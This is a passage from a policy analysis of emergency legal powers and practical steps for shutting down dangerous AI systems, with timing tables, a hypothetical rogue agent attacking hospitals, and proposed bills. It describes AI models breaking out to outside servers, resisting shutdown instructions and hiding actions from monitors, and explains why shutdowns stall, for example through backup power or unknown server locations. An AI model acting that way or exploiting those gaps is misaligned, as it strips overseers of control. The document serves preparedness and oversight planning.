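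In an AI crisis, a governor might try to close a data center under the same powers, though none has yet done so. In November, Newsom proposed a specific power to shut down rogue agents, which suggests that the state doesn't want to depend on its general powers. Many California companies run their models in other states. An order to a company's San Francisco headquarters might work, but the company could argue that California was regulating business nationwide, which the Constitution restricts.

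Courts can also undo a governor's orders, but usually long afterwards. In October 2020, Michigan's Supreme Court held that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had lacked the authority to extend the state's pandemic emergency past 30 April. Her orders had stayed in force for five months after that date.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to a blog post by Goryachev. Goryachev adds that this matters to companies that build agents on someone else's model, because they can disconnect their own products but only the provider can change the model itself.

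The Commission can demand documents from the provider, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may also open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make those promises binding. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk that affects the whole Union only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall doesn't repeat that condition, but the Commission would probably want an evaluation to help defend its decision in court.

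The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days (two weeks) to respond before it acts, but it can skip this step if the matter is too urgent. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to hear the provider before imposing the fine, so a determined company could keep its model online for some time.

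A recall also covers only the EU, so a model on servers in the United States can keep running and serving everyone else. In June the American order removed Fable 5 from Europe within hours, much faster than the EU's ordinary procedure allows.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers some of the broadest emergency powers in any democracy. They can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating or destroying property without compensation. No government used these powers in the Act's first 20 years, not even during the pandemic.

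Ministers can use it only if they are satisfied that an emergency is happening or about to happen, that the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent because existing law would be too slow or too weak. An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes supplies of money, food, water and energy, as well as communications, transport and health services. A large-scale attack on any of these by an AI system would probably qualify, but an AI system's escape alone might not.

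The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. The legal work could then take a few hours if officials already had a draft. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of seeing them, and even with approval they expire after 30 days.

The government could use these powers to close a British data center or order internet companies to block a service. It couldn't switch off a model running in Virginia, and most leading models belong to American companies. Disobeying the regulations carries at most three months in prison, which would do little to deter a company with no staff in the country.

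### China's emergency plans and AI rules

China's national emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the government issued in February 2025, covers AI risks but doesn't set out how to shut down a model. For that, officials would rely on the country's internet and AI rules, which give them several ways to act.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must stop illegal output promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Since November 2025, internet companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. If companies obey, officials would hear of a problem much sooner than the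 American government heard of the flaw in Fable 5.

The Cybersecurity Law also lets the government restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Before the law existed, the authorities responded to riots in the city of Urumqi in July 2009 by cutting off internet access in the surrounding region of Xinjiang within about a day. They fully restored it only ten months later. The shutdown is probably the closest precedent for isolating a runaway system from the network, but it also kept more than 20 million people offline, and no court could review it. Chinese officials may face fewer legal obstacles than American ones, though they would still have to find the system and accept that it was dangerous.

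### The powers ranked by speed

The table ranks the powers by the time from signing an order to its first effect, excluding the time officials need to decide on the order and draft it. The last five have never been used in a comparable way, so their times are estimates from the legal texts.

| Power | From order to effect | Basis | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA order | 10 minutes | Iran, 1979 | Yes, if the threat is partly foreign |
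| Export control letter | 4 hours 39 minutes | Fable 5, 2026 | Yes, if the company complies |
| Governor's order | Same day | California, 2020 | Perhaps, within the state |
| CISA directive | About a day | SolarWinds, 2020 | Only on civilian federal networks |
| Chinese network restriction | About a day | Xinjiang, 2009 | Yes, by isolating it |
| Restraining order | Up to 3 days | Waledac, 2010 | Yes, with evidence and a legal claim |
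| Supply-chain-risk designation | Up to 180 days | Anthropic, 2026 | Only in government use |
| Section 706 | Hours | Estimate | Perhaps, in a war or threat of war |
| Grid security order | Hours | Estimate | Only if it is attacking the grid |
| British emergency regulations | Hours | Estimate | Only in Britain |
| EU recall | Days, or over two weeks if not urgent | Estimate | Only in the EU |
| DPA order | 6 hours to 3 weeks for a reply | Estimate | Hardly |

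### A company that refuses to stop

Suppose an American company runs an AI agent on servers it rents from a cloud provider in Virginia. The agent has customers in 40 countries, and it starts breaking into American hospitals' networks. The company blames its customers and refuses to switch the agent off. At noon on Monday, officials decide the agent has to stop. It hasn't copied itself elsewhere, and the cloud provider will obey a lawful order.

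The three best candidates are an export control letter, an IEEPA order and a restraining order. The time for the letter comes from the Fable 5 case. For the IEEPA order, we assume government lawyers need 24 hours to write it and find a foreign threat to base it on. For the restraining order, we assume they need 12 hours to prepare the court case and the judge then takes six hours to consider it. Switching off the servers takes five hours.

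| | Export control letter | IEEPA order | Restraining order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to obtain | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Hours to carry out | Company refuses | 5 | 5 |
| The agent stops | Not yet | Tuesday, 5 p.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. |

The letter arrives first, but the company could resist it, for example by claiming that using a model isn't an export, or by cutting off its foreign customers and leaving the agent running for Americans. The government would then have to go to court. If its lawyers waited until 9 p.m. on Monday to begin, by which time Anthropic would have complied, the agent would run until 8 p.m. on Tuesday. If they started at noon, while the Commerce Department was writing its letter, trying the letter first would not delay the court case.

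An IEEPA order works even if the company refuses to cooperate, because it bars the cloud provider from doing business with the company. With a finished draft like Carter's, the president could sign within about two hours, and the agent would stop soon after 7 p.m. on Monday. But the draft would have to identify a threat from abroad. That would be easy if foreign customers had told the agent to attack the hospitals. If the agent was acting on its own, the company's customers in 40 countries would not make the threat foreign, and the company would have a good chance of winning in court later.

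The restraining order is the most dependable of the three if the government has good evidence, because the judge can address it to both the company and the cloud provider. It also has the widest range of possible delays. If the judge insisted on a full hearing and took 17 days, as in Anthropic's case, the agent would have more than 400 hours in the hospitals' networks.

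## What would slow the execution of an AI shutdown order

In the example of the agent in Virginia, officials knew which servers it was running on, and the cloud provider obeyed the judge. If either were not true, switching off the servers could take days instead of five hours. The Brown University paper by Colgan and colleagues covers both these practical obstacles and the legal ones.

### Who would have to act

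The Brown paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who must act | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Cancel the system's passwords and network access | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
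| Switch off the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Close the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Cut the facility's network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | Officials must reach many companies, with weak legal powers |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computers abroad |

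The government can give orders at any step, but private companies have to carry out the first five. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because no customer had its own copy. In the paper's main scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space or computers. The license limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted version. Anthropic is in a similar position with the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

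Officials would then have to ask the data center operator, who might not want to cut off a paying customer just because an official asked. A court order would settle the matter but take time to get. Disconnecting the building from the internet would involve more companies, because a large data center may have several carriers, and it would stay online if officials missed even one connection.

Developers are trying to speed up their part of a shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its response system after the Hugging Face breach and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could save hours of argument, but only for models on computers that OpenAI controls.

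### Backup power

Engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails. When the voltage drops, batteries immediately power the computers until a generator starts. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning wheel connected to a diesel engine.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, has recorded three large events of this kind, all in Dominion Energy's service area.

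| Date | Demand that moved to backup power | Time off the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts | Hours, for most of it |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts | Not given |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts | Up to 30 minutes |

The 2024 event began when a part failed on a power line, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, many data centers count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute. They then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts, or 84% of the total, stayed off the grid for hours.

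In 2026 a loose cable on another line caused a larger disconnection. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts left the grid first, which raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts of load followed about a minute later. The customers were back on the grid within half an hour, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, which appear with Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

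These events are good evidence that backup power can take over at dozens of sites at once, but not of how long it would last. In 2024 the data centers disconnected themselves from the grid, and their operators could reconnect when they chose. After a deliberate cut, the generators would run until their fuel ran out, and the operators could order more.

An operator willing to turn off the generators could also turn off the servers directly. Cutting the grid connection is therefore useful mainly against an operator who refuses, and that is the case in which it works most slowly. Suppose a court takes 18 hours to issue an order, as in the Virginia example, and the site has fuel for 24 hours and gets no more. If switching off the servers takes five hours, the two kinds of order compare as follows:

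Order to the operator: 18 + 5 = 23 hours

Order to the utility: 18 + 24 = 42 hours

The second order would work sooner if the backup system failed. AI computing may make that more likely. Its power demand can rise or fall within seconds by as much as a town uses, which damages equipment, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). But officials could hardly count on a failure. Some data centers are also getting their own small grids, and a utility couldn't cut off a site that makes all its own electricity.

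Strain on the wider grid is a smaller obstacle. In July 2026, PJM lost almost 4% of its demand in about a minute and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes. The largest single data center load in the 2024 event was 85 megawatts, so disconnecting one site of that size would hardly be noticeable. Disconnecting a whole region because nobody knew which site to choose would strain the grid more. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can together use up to 6,434 megawatts, 1.7 times the 2026 loss, though operators could limit the shock by disconnecting them in steps.

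### Finding the right building

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that a dangerous system could therefore run in more places than it could have been trained in, and that those places are smaller and harder to see. The developer may know where it trained the model but not where a licensee runs it.

Northern Virginia gives some idea of the numbers. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate data center connections, at 25 to 30 substations, among those that dropped off the grid in July 2024. Each used between 2 and 85 megawatts. The average was

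1,500 / 60 = 25 megawatts

NERC had no register of data centers at the time of the 2026 event. Under its draft rules, owners and operators would have to register a site if it uses at least 50 megawatts and has a high-voltage connection. The average connection in 2024 was half that size, so the register could miss many sites, although a site with several connections could still reach the threshold.

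Even a complete register of data centers would not show which models run in each building. In a colocation data center, the operator may know only which customer rents which machines. Officials would have to identify the company behind the system and ask where its computers are. Tracing the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI took seven days, and that only identified the company. No comparable case shows how long it would then take to find the right machines. A cloud provider with good billing records might find them in minutes, but tracing them through a chain of resellers in several countries could take much longer.

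### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot shut down these copies. It can stop offering the files, and a government can order websites to remove them, but these steps only limit new downloads. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

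How many copies of a model officials must reach depends on what they are trying to stop. If a single agent built on a public model is attacking hospitals, they need to reach only the machines running that agent, not the thousands of other copies. If the danger is that anyone can use the model to attack hospitals, they would have to find every copy. The June order against Fable 5 addressed the second kind of danger. A similar letter about a published model would probably fail, because American export rules exempt software already in wide circulation, and the letter would not bind people abroad in any case.

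The strongest AI systems run across many machines, so few people can run one at home. A government might therefore stop much of the use of a particular public model by asking the large cloud companies to stop running it. No government has tried to withdraw a widely downloaded frontier model, so there is no evidence on how many hours this would take, but the sanctions on Russia's military suppliers are a discouraging comparison.

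### Hospitals and other users

A sudden shutdown also hurts people who have nothing to do with the danger. If a hospital uses a model to sort scans by urgency, its staff can take over, but they will be slower, especially if they haven't practiced. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. The American Security Project (2026) points out in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* that disruptions at AI data centers can spread to other infrastructure, and that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. A hospital that lost its usual service might therefore find no spare capacity elsewhere.

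Shutdown steps differ greatly in how many bystanders they harm. Stopping one company's agent affects that company's customers. Switching off the underlying model affects everyone who uses it. Cutting off a colocation building also stops tenants who don't use AI, which could include the hospitals that officials are trying to protect.

Warning users first reduces this harm but prolongs the attack. Suppose a runaway agent does $2 million of damage an hour, and six hours' notice would let hospitals avoid $20 million in losses. The delay would cost $12 million, so the notice is worth giving. If the agent did more than about $3.3 million of damage an hour, it would be better to stop it at once. Officials would have to guess both figures, and money is a poor measure if patients could die either way.

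Governments could also exempt essential users, but they would need a priority list like the one in the SCATANA plan for airspace, and drawing one up during an emergency is slow. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took 14 days to let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, although part of that time went to negotiating over safeguards. Exemptions make no sense if the model itself is out of control.

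### Added hours

Only some of these delays have a precedent that allows a rough estimate.

| Obstacle | Possible added time | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer argues before complying | Up to 5 hours | Fable 5, 2026 |
| Operator goes to court | About 17 days for a contested injunction | Anthropic's case, 2026 |
| Nobody knows whose system it is | About 7 days | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
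| Network companies must disconnect it | About a day | Xinjiang, 2009 |
| Site switches to backup power | Hours at least | Virginia, 2024 |
| Officials must choose whom to exempt | Up to 14 days | Mythos 5, 2026 |
| Users need time to replace the model | Up to 180 days | The Pentagon's own deadline, 2026 |
| Anyone can download the model | No estimate | None |

Each figure comes from one case, and some of the cases are only loosely comparable to an AI shutdown. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state cut off a whole region through networks it controlled. American officials would have a much smaller target but would have to persuade or compel private carriers. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude when it was in no hurry. Adding the rows together would overstate the delay, since officials could work on several obstacles at once and many emergencies would involve only one or two.

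### Would officials ignore the law in a catastrophe?

If an AI system were killing people, officials probably wouldn't wait for a judge. Colgan and colleagues accept this, so they concentrate on less extreme emergencies.

History supports the concession. Roosevelt closed the banks on doubtful legal authority, and Truman seized the steel mills without any. Officials stretch the law in much milder situations too, as they did to keep the Campbell coal plant open.

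Even a president who ignored the law and acted without a court order would need to know which building to close, and its backup generators would still start when the power was cut. The president would also depend on other people to act. A utility's engineers might hesitate to black out a building full of paying customers without a legal order, much as officers held back the shoot-down order on 11 September. Police could enter the data center and make the operator shut it down, which would probably be quicker than cutting the power.

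Officials would also have to agree that they were facing a catastrophe. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts incidents into three degrees. Incidents of the mildest degree cause less economic damage than the threshold American agencies use to define a national-level event, but an incident could pass that threshold before anyone had added up the losses.

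A day's legal delay may matter little in middling emergencies, which is a weakness of focusing on them. In the Brown paper's scenario, the agent is active for several weeks before the problem surfaces. If that means three weeks (504 hours), an 18-hour wait for a court adds less than 4% to the time it is active. Better monitoring would save far more time. The legal delay matters most when somebody notices the problem early, while the damage is still small. Officials are also least likely to break the law then, even if the incident would later have become a catastrophe.

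## Proposals for new emergency powers over AI

Congress did not have AI in mind when it wrote any of the powers that might stop the agent in Virginia. Since June 2026, members of Congress, the governor of California and Anthropic have proposed new powers. Most of the proposals would let an official order a company to stop a model, which would mainly shorten authorization. In the Fable 5 case, authorization took 4 hours 21 minutes out of 26 hours, so removing it entirely would have saved only about a sixth of the time. A new law could save more time if it also led to earlier reports or made sure that companies can switch their models off.

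### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the House bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their consent. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting the system down.

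A covered incident happens when an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts.

The secretary could act only after a covered incident "has occurred", but most of these incidents need not involve any harm. A system hiding something from its monitors would be enough. The bill is much weaker against misuse. If criminals were about to attack hospitals with a model that had done nothing unintended, no covered incident would have occurred yet.

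Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the June shutdown and the Hugging Face breach (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But Fable 5 was shut down over feared misuse and, on the published facts, had not caused a covered incident. Even under the bill, Lutnick would still have needed export control law to shut it down.

Whether the bill covers the breach itself is less clear, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the models left any such environment when they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was part of structured testing, which the bill doesn't define.

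The bill also covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties, so it would not cover a developer that kept a more dangerous model entirely to itself. OpenAI might have met this condition, because Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently a version of the model that OpenAI had limited to approved partners in June.

### Reporting deadlines

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. California's new plan would allow 48 hours for most serious incidents and 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, according to Newsweek. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models nine days after the intrusion. If its duty to report had begun then, the deadlines would have been:

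| Rule | Deadline | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, 15 days | 4 August | 24 |
| California plan, 48 hours | 22 July | 11 |
| California plan, 24 hours | 21 July | 10 |
| OpenAI's actual announcement | 21 July | 10 |

None of these rules would have produced a report sooner than OpenAI's own announcement. Their deadlines all run from when the company understands what has happened, and reaching that understanding was slow. A rule that covered earlier warning signs might have done better. OpenAI had opened a security incident over related activity on 5 July, and a report within 48 hours would have reached officials four days before the break-in, though they might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's managers did.

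### Companies outside the bill, and companies that refuse

The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and only systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The mid-sized company in the Brown University scenario would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer that licensed the model to it might be large enough, but it cannot switch off the adapted version. The secretary could turn to the data center or cloud provider only if that company met the same conditions.

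A covered company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with the $5,000 maximum under section 706. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue. The secretary must first give notice and offer a hearing, so the fine would not stop a company on the first day.

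If the company still refused, the attorney general could go to court. This would resemble seeking the restraining order in the Virginia example, but the government would have an easier case because disobeying an order issued under the bill would itself be a violation. At present, the government has to show that a dangerous system breaks some law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

The bill could also speed up implementation. CISA would have 90 days to write a rule requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. That deadline looks optimistic, since the Commerce Department took three years to propose identity checks for cloud customers. The emergency power doesn't seem to depend on the rule, so the secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law.

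### California's recommendations

California's proposed shutdown power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Asking the developer to act first adds a step, but American officials, by their own account, also spent part of a Friday in June asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An official with a shutdown order ready could make the request and give the company an hour or two to comply.

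The proposal comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report that Governor Newsom released on 18 November. He had ordered the report in September, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Four outside experts advised on the report, and the state agency that wrote it consulted California's Office of Emergency Services.

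Much of the plan would apply before an emergency. Developers would have to show they can shut their models down, and independent auditors would test models during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

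Auditors could speed up detection if they are willing to report bad news about the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. The report proposes licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them to companies. It also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be the first outsiders willing to tell officials about a problem.

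The plan still has no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Blocking a model before release

The main proposals in the Senate and from Anthropic apply to the release of models, so officials could act before a model had any users. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the government block models it considers unsafe and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters'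 *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A company could challenge a block in federal court. How fast the government could use this power depends on whether a block takes effect before the court rules, which is unclear from the reports. If the block takes effect first, the government could stop a release within hours. If officials had to win in court first, they would probably wait two weeks or more, judging by a contested case like Anthropic's in California.

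By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

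Anthropic has privately offered Congress its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

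Under this test, officials could act before an incident, but only with convincing evidence of a very large danger. Anthropic could have argued that the flaw in Fable 5 was far less dangerous than that. The company therefore has an interest in where Congress sets the threshold, though a high threshold would also protect its competitors and their customers from careless orders.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Assessments would be periodic. If an evaluator assessed a model every three months and a danger appeared the day after one assessment, the government might not hear of it for about 93 days.

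Dario Amodei's plan, published in November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would put evaluators inside the laboratories, which could shorten that gap. It would also let the government block risky training, and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would give a slow government more time before the next danger appears, though it wouldn't make the government any faster. California's cap on self-improvement would work similarly.

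### The newest federal bills

Three other federal proposals were under discussion in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would close the gap that the Kill Switch Act leaves for models without customers. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

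So for about a year and a half, officials could have the power to stop a model without the evaluators who might tell them when to use it. Creating the power first still makes sense, because an order to stop a model needs little more than a statute and a signature, while evaluators have to be hired and given access. But until the evaluators are in place, the government would have to rely on tips like the one from Amazon.

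The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, but like the other two, it would let the government block dangerous models.

None of these three bills would override stronger state laws, but Anthropic's draft would override some, and the Senate negotiators wanted to stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. If Congress passed the Senate version, California might lose its shutdown power before using it.

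| Proposal | Detection | Authorization | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reports within 15 days | Shutdown order after an incident | In a House committee |
| California plan | Reports within 48 or 24 hours, auditors | Shutdown order if a company refuses to act | Recommendations |
| Senate draft | Tests, with the tester undecided | Power to block releases | Talks stalled in September |
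| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators' reports within 72 hours | Power to block release or use | Offered to Congress |
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies | Power to block training | Published in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency halting orders | Discussion draft |

The table has no column for the decision stage because none of the proposals deals with it directly. In June it was the longest stage, at about 17 hours. Officials with a clear legal power might hesitate less, but those who responded to Katrina and the attack on the Capitol had legal powers and still hesitated.

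### Vague triggers and political misuse

Kevin Frazier, who has written on the subject for Lawfare and the libertarian Cato Institute, worries that emergency powers over AI would become normal. The Kill Switch Act clearly specifies who would order shutdowns, but it does not clearly answer the other questions about them that he and Klaassen raised.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is especially broad. A coding agent that ignored an instruction while working on a hospital's computers would seem to fit, even if it hurt nobody. AI systems do unintended things fairly often, so a secretary who wanted to act against a particular developer could probably find an incident that met the definition. The order would still have to be proportionate, but the secretary would be the first to judge whether it was.

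Political misuse is a realistic concern, because a federal court has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech when it excluded the company from federal work. In June, officials also used an emergency order to get promises from Anthropic about its later releases. The Kill Switch Act would not prevent a repeat. Its orders would have no expiry date, and the secretary would have to report each one to Congress but would have no deadline.

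A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but that could be slow. In the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the same court refused to suspend the designation and then took more than five months to rule.

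Emergencies declared under IEEPA have lasted more than nine years on average, which supports Frazier's worry about permanence. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require a declared emergency, so there would be no declaration for a president to renew or for Congress to end. An expiry date would easily fix this without delaying a shutdown order. A restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts 14 days, and shutdown orders could have the same limit. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under that limit officials would have had to justify the last four.

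### The case for a purpose-built power

Supporters answer that without a new power, officials have to stretch an old one. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. Because that law controls what foreigners receive, the order ended up cutting off everyone. Under a statute written for AI, officials could have ordered a narrower measure, such as blocking one kind of request, and the company would have had a formal way to object within two days.

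This is a strong argument for writing a better power, but the Kill Switch Act would not repeal any of the older ones. A commerce secretary who wanted to avoid its conditions could still send an is-informed letter. To make the safeguards binding, Congress would have to say that the new procedure replaces export controls for emergency shutdowns.

Other supporters want Congress to act before a crisis forces it to. Congress can legislate within days or weeks once a crisis has begun, as it did in 1933 and 2008, but lawmakers then have little time to examine what they are passing. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can reliably shut down their agents will be able to release them faster and sell them for riskier work.

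Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favored requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence of support for making companies build an off switch, but weaker evidence of whether voters want the homeland security secretary to control it.

### Between doing nothing and a shutdown

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, objects to the lack of measures between doing nothing and a shutdown. His objection fits the June order well but the Kill Switch Act less well, because the bill would make CISA consider requiring milder measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. CISA could still leave these measures out of its rule. California's report also describes several layers of intervention.

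Milder measures could shorten the decision stage, because officials can take them on weaker evidence. The office in the earlier example received 40 false alarms a year. Waiting six hours before ordering a shutdown cost $220 million, of which $100 million came from ten false shutdowns and $120 million from the damage done during the wait.

Now suppose the office can immediately slow a system to a tenth of its speed, which costs $1 million per false alarm and cuts the damage by 90%. It then uses the six hours to check the report before ordering a shutdown:

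40 × $1 million + 10 × $10 million + 6 × $2 million = $152 million

That is $68 million less than waiting without slowing the system. The saving depends on a slower system doing proportionally less damage. That may be true of a system attacking one hospital after another, but a system that only needed to copy itself once to an outside server could still escape.

### Preparing without a new law

In a 2025 study on loss-of-control emergencies for the research organization RAND, Somani and colleagues put more weight on preparation: naming the people who will decide, holding exercises, setting up reporting channels and agreeing on thresholds for action. Much of this needs no new legislation, and it addresses the stages where governments have lost the most time.

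A reporting channel would have helped in June, when officials heard about the flaw in Fable 5 almost by chance. Thresholds would shorten the argument that follows a report. If officials had already agreed to slow down any system that tried to copy itself to outside servers, they would only have to establish that it had tried. At the Capitol, a named decision-maker with the authority to act might have saved more than two hours.

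The government can do some of this now. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Government lawyers could also draft orders in advance, as President Carter's lawyers did, which would probably save as much time as a new statute. An order under IEEPA would still require a foreign threat.

Plans also decay if nobody uses them, as the FAA found with SCATANA. Exercises are the best protection against this. CISA could test in a single afternoon whether its duty officer can reach someone at every large developer who is able to switch off a model. It should run the test on a Saturday, since the models broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday.
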